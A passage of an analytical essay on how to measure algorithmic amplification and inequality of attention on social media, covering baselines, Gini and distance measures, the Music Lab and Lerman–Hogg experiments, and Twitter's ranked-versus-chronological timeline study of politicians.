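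Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. In November 2024 they ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model with a fixed description of the person it was playing. Every account browsed both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The accounts' tendencies stayed the same, but the two feeds drew on different pools of posts, since only For You included out-of-network ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ranking from the other effects of switching feeds.

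Another approach is to model exposure and engagement separately. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted such a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. Five parameters determine how many posts a user sees and from whom, and a sixth affects how likely the user is to retweet them. The team could then simulate a chronological feed without changing how people respond to posts. The model's weakness is that it has to infer views from the previous month's retweets, because the data don't include them. It also gives users no chance of retweeting a politician or outlet they hadn't retweeted the month before, so it is poorly suited to studying how unknown authors find an audience.

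A new algorithm's effect in the first week may differ from its effect after a year. Stray and colleagues note that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt. Eckles gives the example of a relative who often posts about politics in a way you dislike. A ranked feed might show you a few of those posts along with the relative's fishing photos. A chronological feed would show you more of the political posts at first, but you might then unfollow the relative and see none of them. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed would then reduce your exposure to those posts in the short run but increase it in the long run. Researchers should therefore report the period a measure covers, even if, as Stray and colleagues suspect, only short-run effects can be estimated.

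### Impressions or engagement

Stray and colleagues give two reasons for measuring impressions. First, people have little control over which posts appear in their feeds, so impressions depend more on the algorithm, while likes and shares depend more on the users. Second, seeing a post matters even if the person doesn't react to it.

Suppose an author's posts get 1,000 impressions in a chronological feed, and 5% of these lead to a like, giving 50 likes. A ranked feed then gives the posts 1,500 impressions, but many go to strangers, and only 2% lead to a like, giving 30 likes. The platform has shown the author's posts 50% more often, yet a measure based on likes would show a 40% reduction.

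Engagement can also change when the algorithm doesn't. Pisani and colleagues simulated the effects of warning users in advance about misinformation and of prompting them to think about accuracy. Both measures reduced retweets, although the recommendation settings stayed the same. An analyst with only the retweet counts might have attributed the drop to the recommender system.

Impressions also depend on user behavior, since the ranking relies on what users did before and reposts add further impressions. A study that measures impressions therefore still has to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of behavior.

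The definition of an impression also matters. Huszár and colleagues used the same half-second rule as Lazovich and colleagues, and contrasted it with "render impressions", which apps record whenever they load a post, even if the user scrolls straight past. A feed that people skim would get a much higher count with render impressions.

Whether an algorithm amplifies an account can also depend on whether one measures reach (how many people see the account) or impressions (how many times it appears). *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) compared the chronological and ranked Twitter feeds of 376 Americans in February 2023, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Accounts without a clear political leaning tended to reach more participants in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but to appear fewer times in total.

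I expect a creator who wants replies or sales to care more about engagement. But impressions are a better measure of how a recommender system distributes attention, and reach is a useful second measure.

### The amplification ratio and excess inequality

Let qᵢ be author i's share of impressions under the algorithm studied, and pᵢ the same author's share under the baseline. Two formulas then answer two different questions:

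amplification ratio of author i = qᵢ / pᵢ

excess inequality = I(q) − I(p)

Here, I is any inequality index, such as the Gini index or the top 1% share. The ratio is the attention one author got divided by that author's attention under the baseline. Excess inequality shows whether attention as a whole was more concentrated than under the baseline.

When the ratios compare shares, one author can gain only if another loses, because the average of the ratios, weighted by baseline share, is exactly 1. Raw counts don't have this constraint, so if a ranked feed keeps people scrolling for 20% longer, every author could have a ratio of 1.2 while the distribution stayed the same.

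Huszár and colleagues used reach, and expressed the result as a percentage above or below the baseline:

a = (users reached in the ranked group + 1) / (4 × users reached in the chronological group + 4) − 1

The 4 adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large. A value of 0% means equal reach, and 200% means triple the reach. The added constants prevent division by zero and hardly matter for well-known politicians, but they distort the results for small accounts. If a post reaches four people in the ranked group and one in the chronological group, its proportional reach is equal, yet the formula gives 5/8 − 1, or −37.5%. Applying the formula to a whole platform, where most authors have tiny audiences, would therefore show a lot of spurious suppression.

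Measuring amplification by reach can also give a group a different ratio from all of its members, because audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 10 users in the chronological feed and 10 in the ranked feed. If they reach the same 10 users in the chronological feed but have no users in common in the ranked feed, the party's reach rises from 10 to 20. The party then has a ratio of 2, even though each politician has a ratio of 1. Impressions don't have this problem, because a group's total is the sum of its members' impressions.

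A ratio can also make a small change look large. If toxic posts rise from 1% to 2% of a feed, and political posts from 20% to 40%, both ratios are 2. Morosini and colleagues therefore also use the difference between the two rates, which they call "algorithmic lift". In this example it is 1 percentage point for toxic posts and 20 for political ones. Unlike the ratio, the difference is defined when the baseline is zero, as it often was for toxic posts in one account's chronological feed on one day. A purely in-network baseline is also zero for an author without followers.

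### Five authors and four baselines

Suppose five authors receive 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 of a platform's 100 impressions. The table compares this distribution with four invented baselines. Appeal is the probability that a user who is shown an item likes or chooses it, after controlling for the item's position and other users' choices.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | E | Gini | Excess inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
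| Observed | 60 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.504 | |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | +0.504 |
| Chronological feed | 50 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0.428 | +0.076 |
| Proportional to appeal | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.200 | +0.304 |
| Popularity order | 70 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.580 | −0.076 |

The recommender system made attention more unequal than it is under three of the baselines and less unequal than under the fourth, popularity order. A critic could truthfully say that the feed concentrates attention far beyond what the authors' appeal would justify, and the platform could truthfully reply that it spreads attention more evenly than ranking by popularity would. The ratios also depend on the baseline. Author A's is 3 against equal shares, 2 against appeal, 1.2 against the chronological feed and 0.86 against popularity order.

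The appeal baseline gives authors attention in proportion to their appeal, but a baseline could instead show each reader the post they are most likely to enjoy. If all readers had the same tastes and saw one post each, they would all see a post by author A. The Gini index would then be 0.8, and the observed distribution would have an excess inequality of −0.296 relative to this baseline. The platform can therefore appear to increase or reduce inequality depending on which baseline is used, even when readers' tastes are the same.

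### Who gained and who lost

Suppose the platform changes its ranking so that the five authors' positions reverse: A gets 4 impressions, B 6, C still 10, D 20 and E 60. E's impressions have risen fifteenfold and A's have fallen by 93%, but the Gini index is still 0.504 because it doesn't depend on which author has which count. Excess inequality is therefore unchanged against every baseline, so a difference between two indices can fail to reflect even very large amplification.

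To detect it, we have to compare the distributions author by author. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

D = ½ Σᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

D is the fraction of impressions that would have to move from one author to another to turn the baseline into the observed distribution. It is 0 if every author has the same share in both, and 1 if the two distributions have no authors in common. Between the original distribution and the chronological feed, the authors' shares differ by 10, 5, 2, 2 and 1 percentage points. These add up to 20 points, and D is half of that, or 0.10.

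| Baseline | Excess inequality, before and after the reversal | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | +0.504 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chronological feed | +0.076 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Proportional to appeal | +0.304 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Popularity order | −0.076 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Only the equal-shares row stays the same, because swapping shares between authors makes no difference when the baseline treats them all alike. The distance also has a limitation, since it doesn't show whether the platform concentrated attention or spread it. Before the reversal, it is 0.10 for both the chronological feed and popularity order, although the platform concentrated attention relative to one and spread it relative to the other. Excess inequality and the distance are therefore best reported together, with individual ratios to show who gained.

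Something similar to this reversal happened on Twitter. Efstratiou and colleagues calculated a centralization index, which measures how far the leading account's reach exceeds everyone else's. It was 0.24 in the chronological feeds and 0.46 in the ranked ones. Much of the increase came from Elon Musk, whose account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones.

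Below Musk, the accounts in second to tenth place reached between 74 and 32 participants each in the chronological feeds, and between 68 and 34 in the ranked ones. But eight of those nine accounts were different. In the ranked feeds, the New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN dropped out of the top ten, and accounts such as those of the commentators Jack Posobiec and the Hodgetwins entered it. The Associated Press fell from 52 participants to 12. An index calculated on those nine places would have shown almost no difference between the feeds.

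With small samples, luck alone can make the distance much larger than zero. Suppose two identical systems each distribute impressions by lottery, with an average of one per author. The distance between their results would be about 0.52, which is also the Gini index of such a lottery, because both measures depend on the average gap between two random counts. With an average of 100 impressions per author, the distance would be about 0.06. In the chronological feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues studied, accounts reached an average of only 1.4 participants, so a distance calculated over all of them would be large even between two samples of the same feed. Researchers can estimate this effect by randomly splitting the users of one feed into two groups and measuring the distance between the groups' distributions of impressions. Only a distance clearly above that level is evidence that the algorithm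 moved attention from some authors to others.

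## Inequality that audiences produce by themselves

The five-author example used an invented Gini index of 0.20 for attention in proportion to appeal. To measure real inequality, researchers have built small websites where people choose among songs or news stories, and controlled what visitors know about each other's choices. Attention on these sites was also unequal, even though none of them had a personalized recommender system.

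Audiences can make attention unequal in several ways. Some items appeal to a larger share of the people who see them. People also imitate one another, and *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives two reasons for this. Nobody can try every song or book, so people take popularity as a sign of quality, and many people enjoy having heard or read the same things as their friends. Finally, the attention an item has already received can raise its chance of receiving more, a process called cumulative advantage.

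Small differences in appeal can lead to large differences in attention. Salganik and Watts cite the economist Sherwin Rosen, who explained superstars by arguing that a great novel costs about as much as an average one, so everyone can have the great one. Its author may then sell many times as many copies as a slightly less gifted rival.

Cumulative advantage is harder to attribute to the audience alone, because people need some way to learn what others chose before them. At a restaurant, they may see a queue outside. On a platform, they often see a like count or a ranking, and the platform decides whether to use either.

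### How equal authors end up unequal

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn. In an example with five authors whose posts are equally good, each author starts with one point. Readers then arrive one at a time. Each reader picks an author with a probability equal to that author's share of the points, and the chosen author gains a point.

The first reader picks each author with a probability of 1/5. Suppose that reader picks author A, who now has two of the six points. The second reader picks A with a probability of 1/3, and each of the others with a probability of 1/6. If the second reader also picks A, the third reader picks A with a probability of 3/7. A is no better than the other authors but is already three times as likely to be picked as any of them.

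After thousands of readers, the shares stabilize because one more point hardly changes them. Over many runs, the leading author ends up with an average of about 46% of the points, and the others with about 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. The average Gini index for n equal authors is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 0.4 for five authors and almost 0.5 for a large number.

In a lottery, the effect of luck shrinks as the number of readers grows, but in the urn the index stays around 0.4 however many readers arrive. Early readers have most of the influence, so the outcome is more stable when authors already have an established record. If each author started with ten points, the index would average only about 0.14.

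Attention accumulates in the same way whether readers deliberately copy each other or just pick from the top of a list that the platform sorts by popularity, so researchers can't tell from the final counts which happened.

### The Music Lab experiments

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a process like this with real people. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, visited a site called Music Lab. It offered 48 songs by bands they were very unlikely to know. Participants could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads.

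The site randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. People in one group, the independent condition, saw only the names of the bands and songs, in a random order that differed from person to person. People in the other eight groups, called worlds, also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately, so the researchers could compare eight outcomes from the same starting point.

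They did this twice. In the first experiment, all participants saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, the songs were in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top. Salganik and Watts later ran a third experiment with the single-column layout. Its 2,930 participants were older and more international, and there were enough of them for two worlds and an independent condition.

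| Experiment | Order of songs in the worlds | Gini, independent condition | Gini, worlds | Excess inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| 2 | Most downloaded first | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| 3 | Most downloaded first | 0.27 | Similar to experiment 2 | |

In both of the original experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. Sorting songs by popularity in experiment 2 raised inequality so much that even its most equal world was more unequal than any world in experiment 1, because sorting concentrated listening on the most popular song. When the order was random, participants had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing a song of average popularity. When the site sorted the songs, these figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

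Different songs were most popular in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Predicting songs' download shares in one of the worlds from their shares in the independent condition of experiment 2 would give an error only 16% smaller, on average, than guessing that all songs would do equally well.

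Between experiments 1 and 2 the menu changed, and the typical Gini index in the worlds rose from about 0.34 to 0.50. Largely the same songs did well, though (the correlation between their average ranks was 0.93). Between experiments 2 and 3 the audience changed. Inequality stayed about the same, but the correlation between ranks was only 0.52. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with mostly teenage participants, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older participants. The audience seems to have had more influence on which songs did well, and the menu on how far ahead they got. A platform could therefore concentrate attention heavily without favoring anyone in particular.

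Experiment 2 changed more than the sorting, since the grid also became a list and the proportion of women rose from 36% to 74%. Neither change is likely to explain the result. The independent condition became slightly less unequal with the list, so the new layout probably made the increase smaller, and inequality was similar in experiment 3, where 38% of participants were women.

The real world may well be more unequal than Music Lab. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger with marketing and media coverage, and they suspect that the short list of songs also weakened it in the experiment. Still, the Gini indices above 0.95 on Twitter can't be compared directly with the 0.56 of the most unequal Music Lab world. Twitter users start with very different numbers of followers and post at very different rates, while the songs all started with zero downloads.

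### The independent condition as a baseline

The independent condition measures existing preferences well because its participants couldn't see what anyone else had chosen. Each participant also saw the songs in a different random order, so no song benefited from a good place on the menu. If one song got twice as many downloads as another, the difference must have come from something about the song, the tastes of these participants, or luck.

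Luck produced a substantial part of this inequality. The independent condition had about 1,400 participants in each experiment, twice as many as a world, so the researchers split it randomly in half before calculating the index. Otherwise it would have looked more equal just because luck evens out over more downloads. Half of the group in experiment 1 made about 790 downloads, or 16 per song. If every song had been equally appealing, chance alone would still have produced a Gini index of about 0.14 in experiment 1 and 0.12 in experiment 2. Independent sources of variation add up roughly as squares, so the part due to real differences between songs was about √(0.24² − 0.14²), or 0.19, in experiment 1 and 0.15 in experiment 2.

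The baseline also includes the appeal of the titles. Participants saw only the names before choosing what to play. They played fewer than four songs on average, and half played no more than one, so a good song with a dull title could easily do badly. This means that appeal isn't the same as quality, which isn't necessarily a flaw for a study of social media, where people also decide from a first line or a thumbnail whether to look further.

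### Five ways to order the same stories

In Music Lab's second experiment, people saw the download counts and the sorted list together, so either could have caused the extra inequality. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, removed the counts. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look through 100 science stories and vote for those they thought important. They excluded careless participants, such as people who voted for more than 20 stories, which left 1,518. Participants could not see any votes and did not know how the site had ordered the stories.

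Lerman and Hogg used five orderings, one of which was random for each person. The random ordering let them measure a story's appeal, which they defined as the fraction of people who voted for it. The most appealing stories got about four times as many votes as the least appealing. The random ordering also let them measure position bias, the tendency to pay more attention to items near the top. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down, so position mattered at least as much as the story itself.

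The table compares the orderings. Lerman and Hogg ran two of them twice, with separate groups of people, so each of those has two correlations.

| Ordering | Correlation between votes and appeal | Inequality of votes (Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Random for each person | Used to define appeal | Lowest |
| Most recently voted for first | 0.69 and 0.70 | Slightly higher |
| Most votes first | 0.53 and 0.56 | High |
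| The same fixed order for everyone | 0.36 | High |
| The fixed order reversed | 0.35 | High |

Votes were very unequal under the fixed orders because everyone looked at the same few stories. Imitation and cumulative advantage played no part, since earlier votes had no effect on later ones. When the site instead put the most recently voted-for story first, many different stories spent time at the top.

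Ordering by votes did produce cumulative advantage. After about 50 people had voted, the list hardly changed, so a better story further down had little chance of catching up. The two groups that used this ordering ended up with nearly the same Gini index, but different stories got the most votes. Lerman and Hogg report that among the most appealing quarter of the stories, the correlation between the two groups' votes was only 0.34, compared with 0.81 when recent votes determined the order.

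Salganik and colleagues attributed the inequality in their Music Lab worlds to social influence, but Lerman and Hogg show that sorting by popularity can produce inequality even if nobody knows what is popular. They also mention a reanalysis of the Music Lab data in which a song's position explained much of its short-term popularity. Position bias is a human habit, but the list's designer decides which items benefit from it. The higher inequality in experiment 2 is therefore better understood as the joint effect of an audience and a very simple ranking algorithm.

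Ordering by votes had some benefit for readers. For most readers, at least 40% of the first 20 stories came from the most appealing fifth, twice the share that a random order would give. A platform that ordered stories randomly to be fair to authors would show its users fewer appealing stories.

Some platforms may be able to reduce the effect of position with little harm to their business. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024), researchers at an online shop corrected for position in their recommendations. This spread views and purchases or other interactions more evenly across products, without hurting user engagement or financial results. Part of the earlier concentration presumably came from where products had appeared rather than how much customers wanted them.

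### Adding visible votes

The same two researchers then put the vote counts back. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, used the same kind of list and a simple model of voting:

probability of a vote = appeal of the story × probability of seeing it at that position

If 1,000 people see two stories that each have an appeal of 0.1, and everyone notices the top one but only a fifth notice the middle one, the model predicts 100 votes for the top story and 20 for the middle one. After estimating appeal and position bias from the random order, the researchers could calculate how many votes a story should get without visible counts and treat the rest as the effect of the counts.

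Stories with high vote counts got about twice as many votes, relative to this prediction, as stories with low counts. Average appeal was three times as high in the top quarter of stories as in the bottom quarter, and the ratio for position was four. Hogg and Lerman conclude that visible votes matter about half as much as content or position. But the effects multiply, so a story in the top group on all three could expect 3 × 4 × 2, or 24, times as many votes as one in the bottom group on all three.

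Visible votes raised the Gini index both when articles stayed in a fixed order and when recent votes determined the order. Participants who could see votes also spent about 20% less time on the task, and those who opened any articles opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 when votes were hidden. Votes followed appeal about as closely in both cases, as far as the experiment could measure. More inequality therefore doesn't always mean that an audience has become worse at finding what it likes.

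### Luck among influencers

Followers accumulate over a longer period than downloads, and people can correct early mistakes by following someone better. Ionescu, Hannák and Pagan (2023), in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, modeled whether they would. Their creators differ in quality, and all users agree on who is better. In each round, the platform recommends one creator to each user, who follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. The probability that the platform recommends a creator is proportional to

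(1 + number of followers)^b

If b is 0, all creators have the same chance of being recommended. If b is 1, a creator's chance is proportional to their number of followers, much as in the Pólya urn. If b is infinite, the platform recommends only the creator with the most followers.

With an infinite b, luck largely determines which creator gets the most followers. Suppose there are ten creators and 10,000 users. Nobody has followers at first, so the first round's recommendations are random and each creator gets about 1,000 followers. The seventh-best creator happens to get 1,050, the most of any, so the platform recommends that creator to everyone in the second round. Users who follow one of the six better creators aren't interested, but the 3,000 or so who follow the three worse ones accept. The seventh-best creator now has about 4,000 followers, the best one still has about 1,000, and these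 counts no longer change. With many users, the best of n creators ends up with the most followers with a probability of only 1/n.

For any finite b, the best creator always has some chance of being recommended, so every user eventually finds them, but this can take a very long time. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 100 creators and 10,000 users for 1,000 rounds. With b at 1, many creators had only about an even chance of finishing at least as high in the popularity ranking as in the quality ranking.

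Even in the extreme case, better creators get more followers on average over many runs. A system can therefore look fair because creators of a given quality do fine on average, even though each creator's outcome depends on luck. Users' and creators' interests also conflict in the model, because users were most satisfied with b around 1, while most creators had a better chance of a fair outcome when the platform slightly favored less popular creators.

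All of this luck arises even though everyone has the same taste and judges quality perfectly. Real audiences disagree and make mistakes, which could spread attention more evenly or add more luck.

### From a heavy tail to a cause

Attention on social media has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large values are much more common than they would be in a bell curve. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a heavy tail is a sign of an algorithm at work, though people often treat it as one. The final counts from Music Lab's second experiment had a Gini index of around 0.5, and a Pólya urn with 48 equally good songs produces roughly the same value. An analyst who had only those counts couldn't have told whether some songs were better than others, let alone whether imitation or sorting caused the inequality.

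Two recent studies of real platforms lean in opposite directions. Pecile and colleagues, who found the stable inequality on X, YouTube and Gab described earlier, believe that its cause lies deeper than algorithms. They report that a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, almost always fitted the data better than an exponential distribution, both for likes and comments and for the number of posts that users wrote. The result for posts is some evidence for their view, since a recommender system doesn't write posts, though it may lead the users it promotes to post more.

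Pecile and colleagues' longest dataset covers YouTube news channels from 2006 to 2024, while YouTube repeatedly rebuilt its recommender system. Inequality in likes and comments fell slightly over that period, whereas we might expect it to have risen if recommender systems were its main cause. But the study used the logarithmic Gini index, which tends to fall when overall activity grows, so the fall may not be real. The data are also selective. The posts on X were about a climate conference, the war in Ukraine, *Game of Thrones* or NASA, those on Gab mentioned Trump or Biden, and the YouTube news dataset contains fewer than 3,000 channels. Inequality among accounts that post about one subject may follow a very different pattern from inequality across a platform.

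Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, attribute more of the inequality to algorithms. They studied monthly earnings on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, in 2018, 2021 and 2024. Patreon does little to help creators find an audience, so they used earnings there to indicate how much attention creators got elsewhere. To compare platforms, they kept only creators who listed a single social media account or none.

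They fitted a power law to the earnings on each platform. Its exponent, α, is lower when large earnings are more common. It was 1.8 for YouTube, 1.84 for Instagram, 1.93 for Twitch, 1.94 for Facebook, 2.24 for creators with no social media account and 2.35 for Twitter. On most platforms α fell over time, as one would expect if recommender systems had become more important.

Their explanation is a version of the urn in which new creators keep arriving. With probability γ, a new view or follow goes to a random creator. Otherwise it goes to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. The longer a creator has been there, the more attention they accumulate. If γ is 0.5, for example, the 100th creator to join has about 22 times as much attention as the 5,000th by the time there are 10,000, although they are all equally good. The exponent in this model is

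α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

Strauss and colleagues interpret γ as the platform's willingness to show less popular creators, but it could just as well describe how often fans try somebody unknown. Because γ is a probability, α can't be lower than 2 in the model. An exponent of 1.8 would require a γ of −0.25. They interpret values below 2 as a sign of even larger stars than the standard model predicts. That may be right, but then something other than the model's mechanism must be producing them.

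Creators who list no social media account are the closest thing in the data to a control group, because they have no listed feed that could promote them. Their earnings still follow a power law, and the highest earner in the dataset, at $211,321 a month, is one of them. Twitter also fits the theory poorly, because it had a ranked feed in all three years and yet has the highest exponent.

Several other differences between the platforms could explain the exponents:

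- Creators with many paying members were the least likely to disclose their earnings, so Strauss and colleagues estimated the missing figures from the number of members and a few other characteristics. The exponent depends heavily on exactly these creators.
- In 2024, 58% of the creators on Twitter made adult content, compared with 12% on YouTube. Their fans may pay in a different way.
- The power law covers more than half of the creators on Twitch but only the top 5% on Twitter, so the exponents describe different parts of the distribution. By a simpler measure, Twitter and YouTube are about equally unequal, with average earnings a little over five times the median on both.
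- The data include 414 creators on Instagram in 2018 and 20,876 in 2024. A change in who joined could have lowered the exponent without any change in the algorithm.

Strauss and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the version published in July 2026, where they call algorithms "a plausible driver" and add that the share of followers who become paying fans, and how much they are willing to pay, may be just as important. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because neither study observes the same audience under two different systems. A heavy tail that lasts and a heavy tail that grows could each result from almost any mixture of causes.

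### Preferences and presentation

Using appeal as a baseline assumes that people have preferences before a platform shows them anything. Many psychologists doubt this. Salganik and Watts themselves think people construct their preferences partly from the situation in which they choose, including what others have done. If so, choices made in the independent condition show what people really want no better than choices made from a list sorted by popularity.

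The experiments give this objection some support. In Hogg and Lerman's study, people who opened an article voted for it 50% of the time when they couldn't see votes and 66% of the time when they could. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same articles, so seeing votes changed what people thought of the articles they opened, not only which ones they opened. In Music Lab, the Gini index of the independent condition fell from 0.24 to 0.19 when the menu changed from a grid to a list, and Salganik and Watts believe the new layout was the cause.

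The best reply is that a random order gives every item the same chance of every position, so the advantages of position average out over many people. Presentation can still influence voting, and people may vote for more stories in one layout than in another. But if a story gets three times as many votes as its neighbor under random ordering, the difference isn't due to its place on the list. A baseline needs only this comparison between items, not a preference that is independent of all circumstances.

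This reply works for position, but less well for the things that stay the same while the order varies. All participants saw the same 48 songs or 100 stories, and a mediocre song may do well among bad ones. Appeal also depends on the audience. The songs' appeal to participants in Music Lab's second experiment had a correlation of only 0.37 with their appeal to participants in the third. A platform using an appeal baseline would have to decide whose preferences to measure.

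On a large platform, that choice can determine the result. Suppose that 2% of users are interested in baking, and that 40% of them would like the baker's loaf if they saw it, while nobody else would. If the loaf were shown to random users, 0.8% of them would like it. A joke that 4% of all users would like is five times as appealing to that random audience. But the baker's receptive audience is the users who would want to see such posts if the platform offered them. Among these users, the loaf is ten times as appealing as the joke, assuming they are as likely as anyone else to like the joke. A baseline from random users would give most of the attention to the joke, so a recommender system that showed the loaf to the 2% interested in baking would appear to be amplifying the baker.

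## The reverse-chronological feed as the baseline

A reverse-chronological feed avoids the question of whose tastes to measure. It offers the loaf to the baker's 800 followers, who asked for the baker's posts by following the account. Researchers have used this baseline more than any other, partly for that reason and partly because it is simple. Anyone with the follow graph and the time of each post can reconstruct it without imitating a trained model. People have also used such a feed in practice. Twitter's home timeline was chronological until 2016, and users could still switch back to that order afterwards. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, consider the baseline especially relevant because users had this choice. Lawmakers also favor it, as the exemption in the Eshoo and Malinowski bill shows.

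However, people choose accounts, not individual posts. Someone who follows a news agency for the big stories gets the small ones as well. Earlier recommendations also influenced which accounts people follow.

According to Huszár and colleagues, Twitter's reverse-chronological feed included Retweets by followed accounts, placed by the time of the Retweet, and dropped some duplicates when several accounts had Retweeted the same Tweet. A Retweet can bring an old post back to the top and show readers an author they don't follow. In the 2023 data that Milli and colleagues collected, only 69% of the Tweets in readers' chronological feeds came from accounts they followed, presumably because of Retweets. A popular post can therefore reach many people who don't follow its author, even without ranking.

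### What chronological order rewards

A chronological feed can distribute attention very unequally. If followers read everything, an author's impressions equal the number of followers multiplied by the number of posts. The table shows this calculation for five invented authors, and its last column shows the impressions if each reader sees only the newest post from each account.

| Author | Followers | Posts per day | Impressions | Share | Share with one post per account |
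|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 87% | 50% |
| B | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% | 20% |
| C | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2% | 10% |
| D | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2% | 10% |
| E | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 10% |

The Gini index is 0.36 for followers but 0.72 for impressions, because the author with the most followers also posts the most. If the feed shows only one post per account, the index for impressions falls to 0.36. A ranked feed that gave these authors impressions with an index of 0.5 would reduce inequality compared with the ordinary chronological feed but increase it compared with the one-post-per-account version, even though both chronological feeds show the newest posts first and use the same follow graph.

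Most people don't read everything, so authors compete for places. Take a reader who follows a news agency that posts 96 times a day and 39 people who each post twice a day. The agency writes 96 of the day's 174 posts, so if the reader looks at the newest 20, about 11 of them come from the agency. Pisani and colleagues use the same rule to simulate a chronological feed:

probability that a post is by author i = posts by i / posts by all the accounts the reader follows

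A friend who posted four times a day instead of two would nearly double their share of this feed. If all forty accounts doubled their output, their shares would stay the same, and the reader would have twice as many posts to get through.

Chronological order also favors authors who post when their readers are online. If posts arrive evenly through the day, each one drops out of this reader's newest 20 in less than three hours. At breakfast, the reader won't see a friend's 3 a.m. post without scrolling further. Pisani and colleagues' simulation can't measure this advantage because it adds up posts over whole periods, regardless of order. But the effect is visible in Milli and colleagues' data, where the median Tweet was 92 minutes old in the chronological feeds and 15 hours old in the ranked ones.

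Having many followers is arguably a good reason to get attention, and a much better one than posting every fifteen minutes. It isn't obvious that a ranked feed is unfair to an author who loses only the advantage of posting often.

### Twitter's experiment with politicians

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues compared this control group with a treatment group, another random 4% of accounts, which had the ranked timeline. Twitter assigned existing accounts when the experiment began in June 2016 and newer ones when they were created, so people in the control group had never had a ranked home timeline. In 2020 the control group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

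The team identified 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. It then counted how many people in each legislator's country saw that legislator's Tweets between April 1 and August 15, 2020.

After adjustment for the treatment group's larger size, Labour's tweets in the UK reached 2.12 times as many people on ranked timelines as on chronological ones, an amplification of 112%, compared with 176% for the Conservatives. The gap was wider in Canada, with 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In six of the seven countries, all but Germany, the largest mainstream party on the right was amplified significantly more than its counterpart on the left. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country, and amplification did not differ consistently between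 governments and oppositions.

Every major party's figure was above 0%, but politicians did not necessarily gain at the expense of other authors. Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter tests in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and people who scroll further see more posts from politicians and other authors alike.

A high ratio can also result from low reach in the chronological feed. Suppose two politicians each reach 300 people in the ranked feed. One posts ten times a day and reaches 250 people in an equally large chronological group, while the other posts once a day and reaches 100. Their amplification is 20% and 200%, although their audiences in the ranked feed are the same size. Differences in how often or when parties post could therefore contribute to the gaps in amplification between them. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties' different strategies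 on Twitter may explain the results, and they leave the mechanism to future research.

The control group still got recommendations in search, trends, notifications, emails and the "Who to follow" panel. Some people in the treatment group used an option in the mobile apps to temporarily see the newest Tweets first, but the team still counted them as having the ranked feed. Both of these probably made the groups more alike, as did interference between the groups, because people in the control group saw what people in the treatment group had shared.

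### Party totals and individual politicians

When Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician separately, the party differences were no longer statistically significant. Amplification was as high as 400% for some politicians and below zero for others.

The two results are compatible because a party's ratio can differ from its members' ratios when their audiences overlap. In an invented example, two parties have two politicians each. After adjustment for group size, each politician reaches 100 users in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked one, which is an amplification of 100%.

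| | Party X, chronological | Party X, ranked | Party Y, chronological | Party Y, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of first politician | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Reach of second politician | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Users who saw both | 0 | 114 | 50 | 0 |
| Reach of the party | 200 | 286 | 150 | 400 |

Two parties can have different amplification even when ranking amplifies each of their politicians equally. If ranking shows party X's politicians to many of the same people and party Y's to different people, party X could have an amplification of 43% and party Y 167%, the same figures as in Canada. Huszár and colleagues offer overlapping audiences as a possible explanation, but this doesn't establish that overlap caused the Canadian gap.

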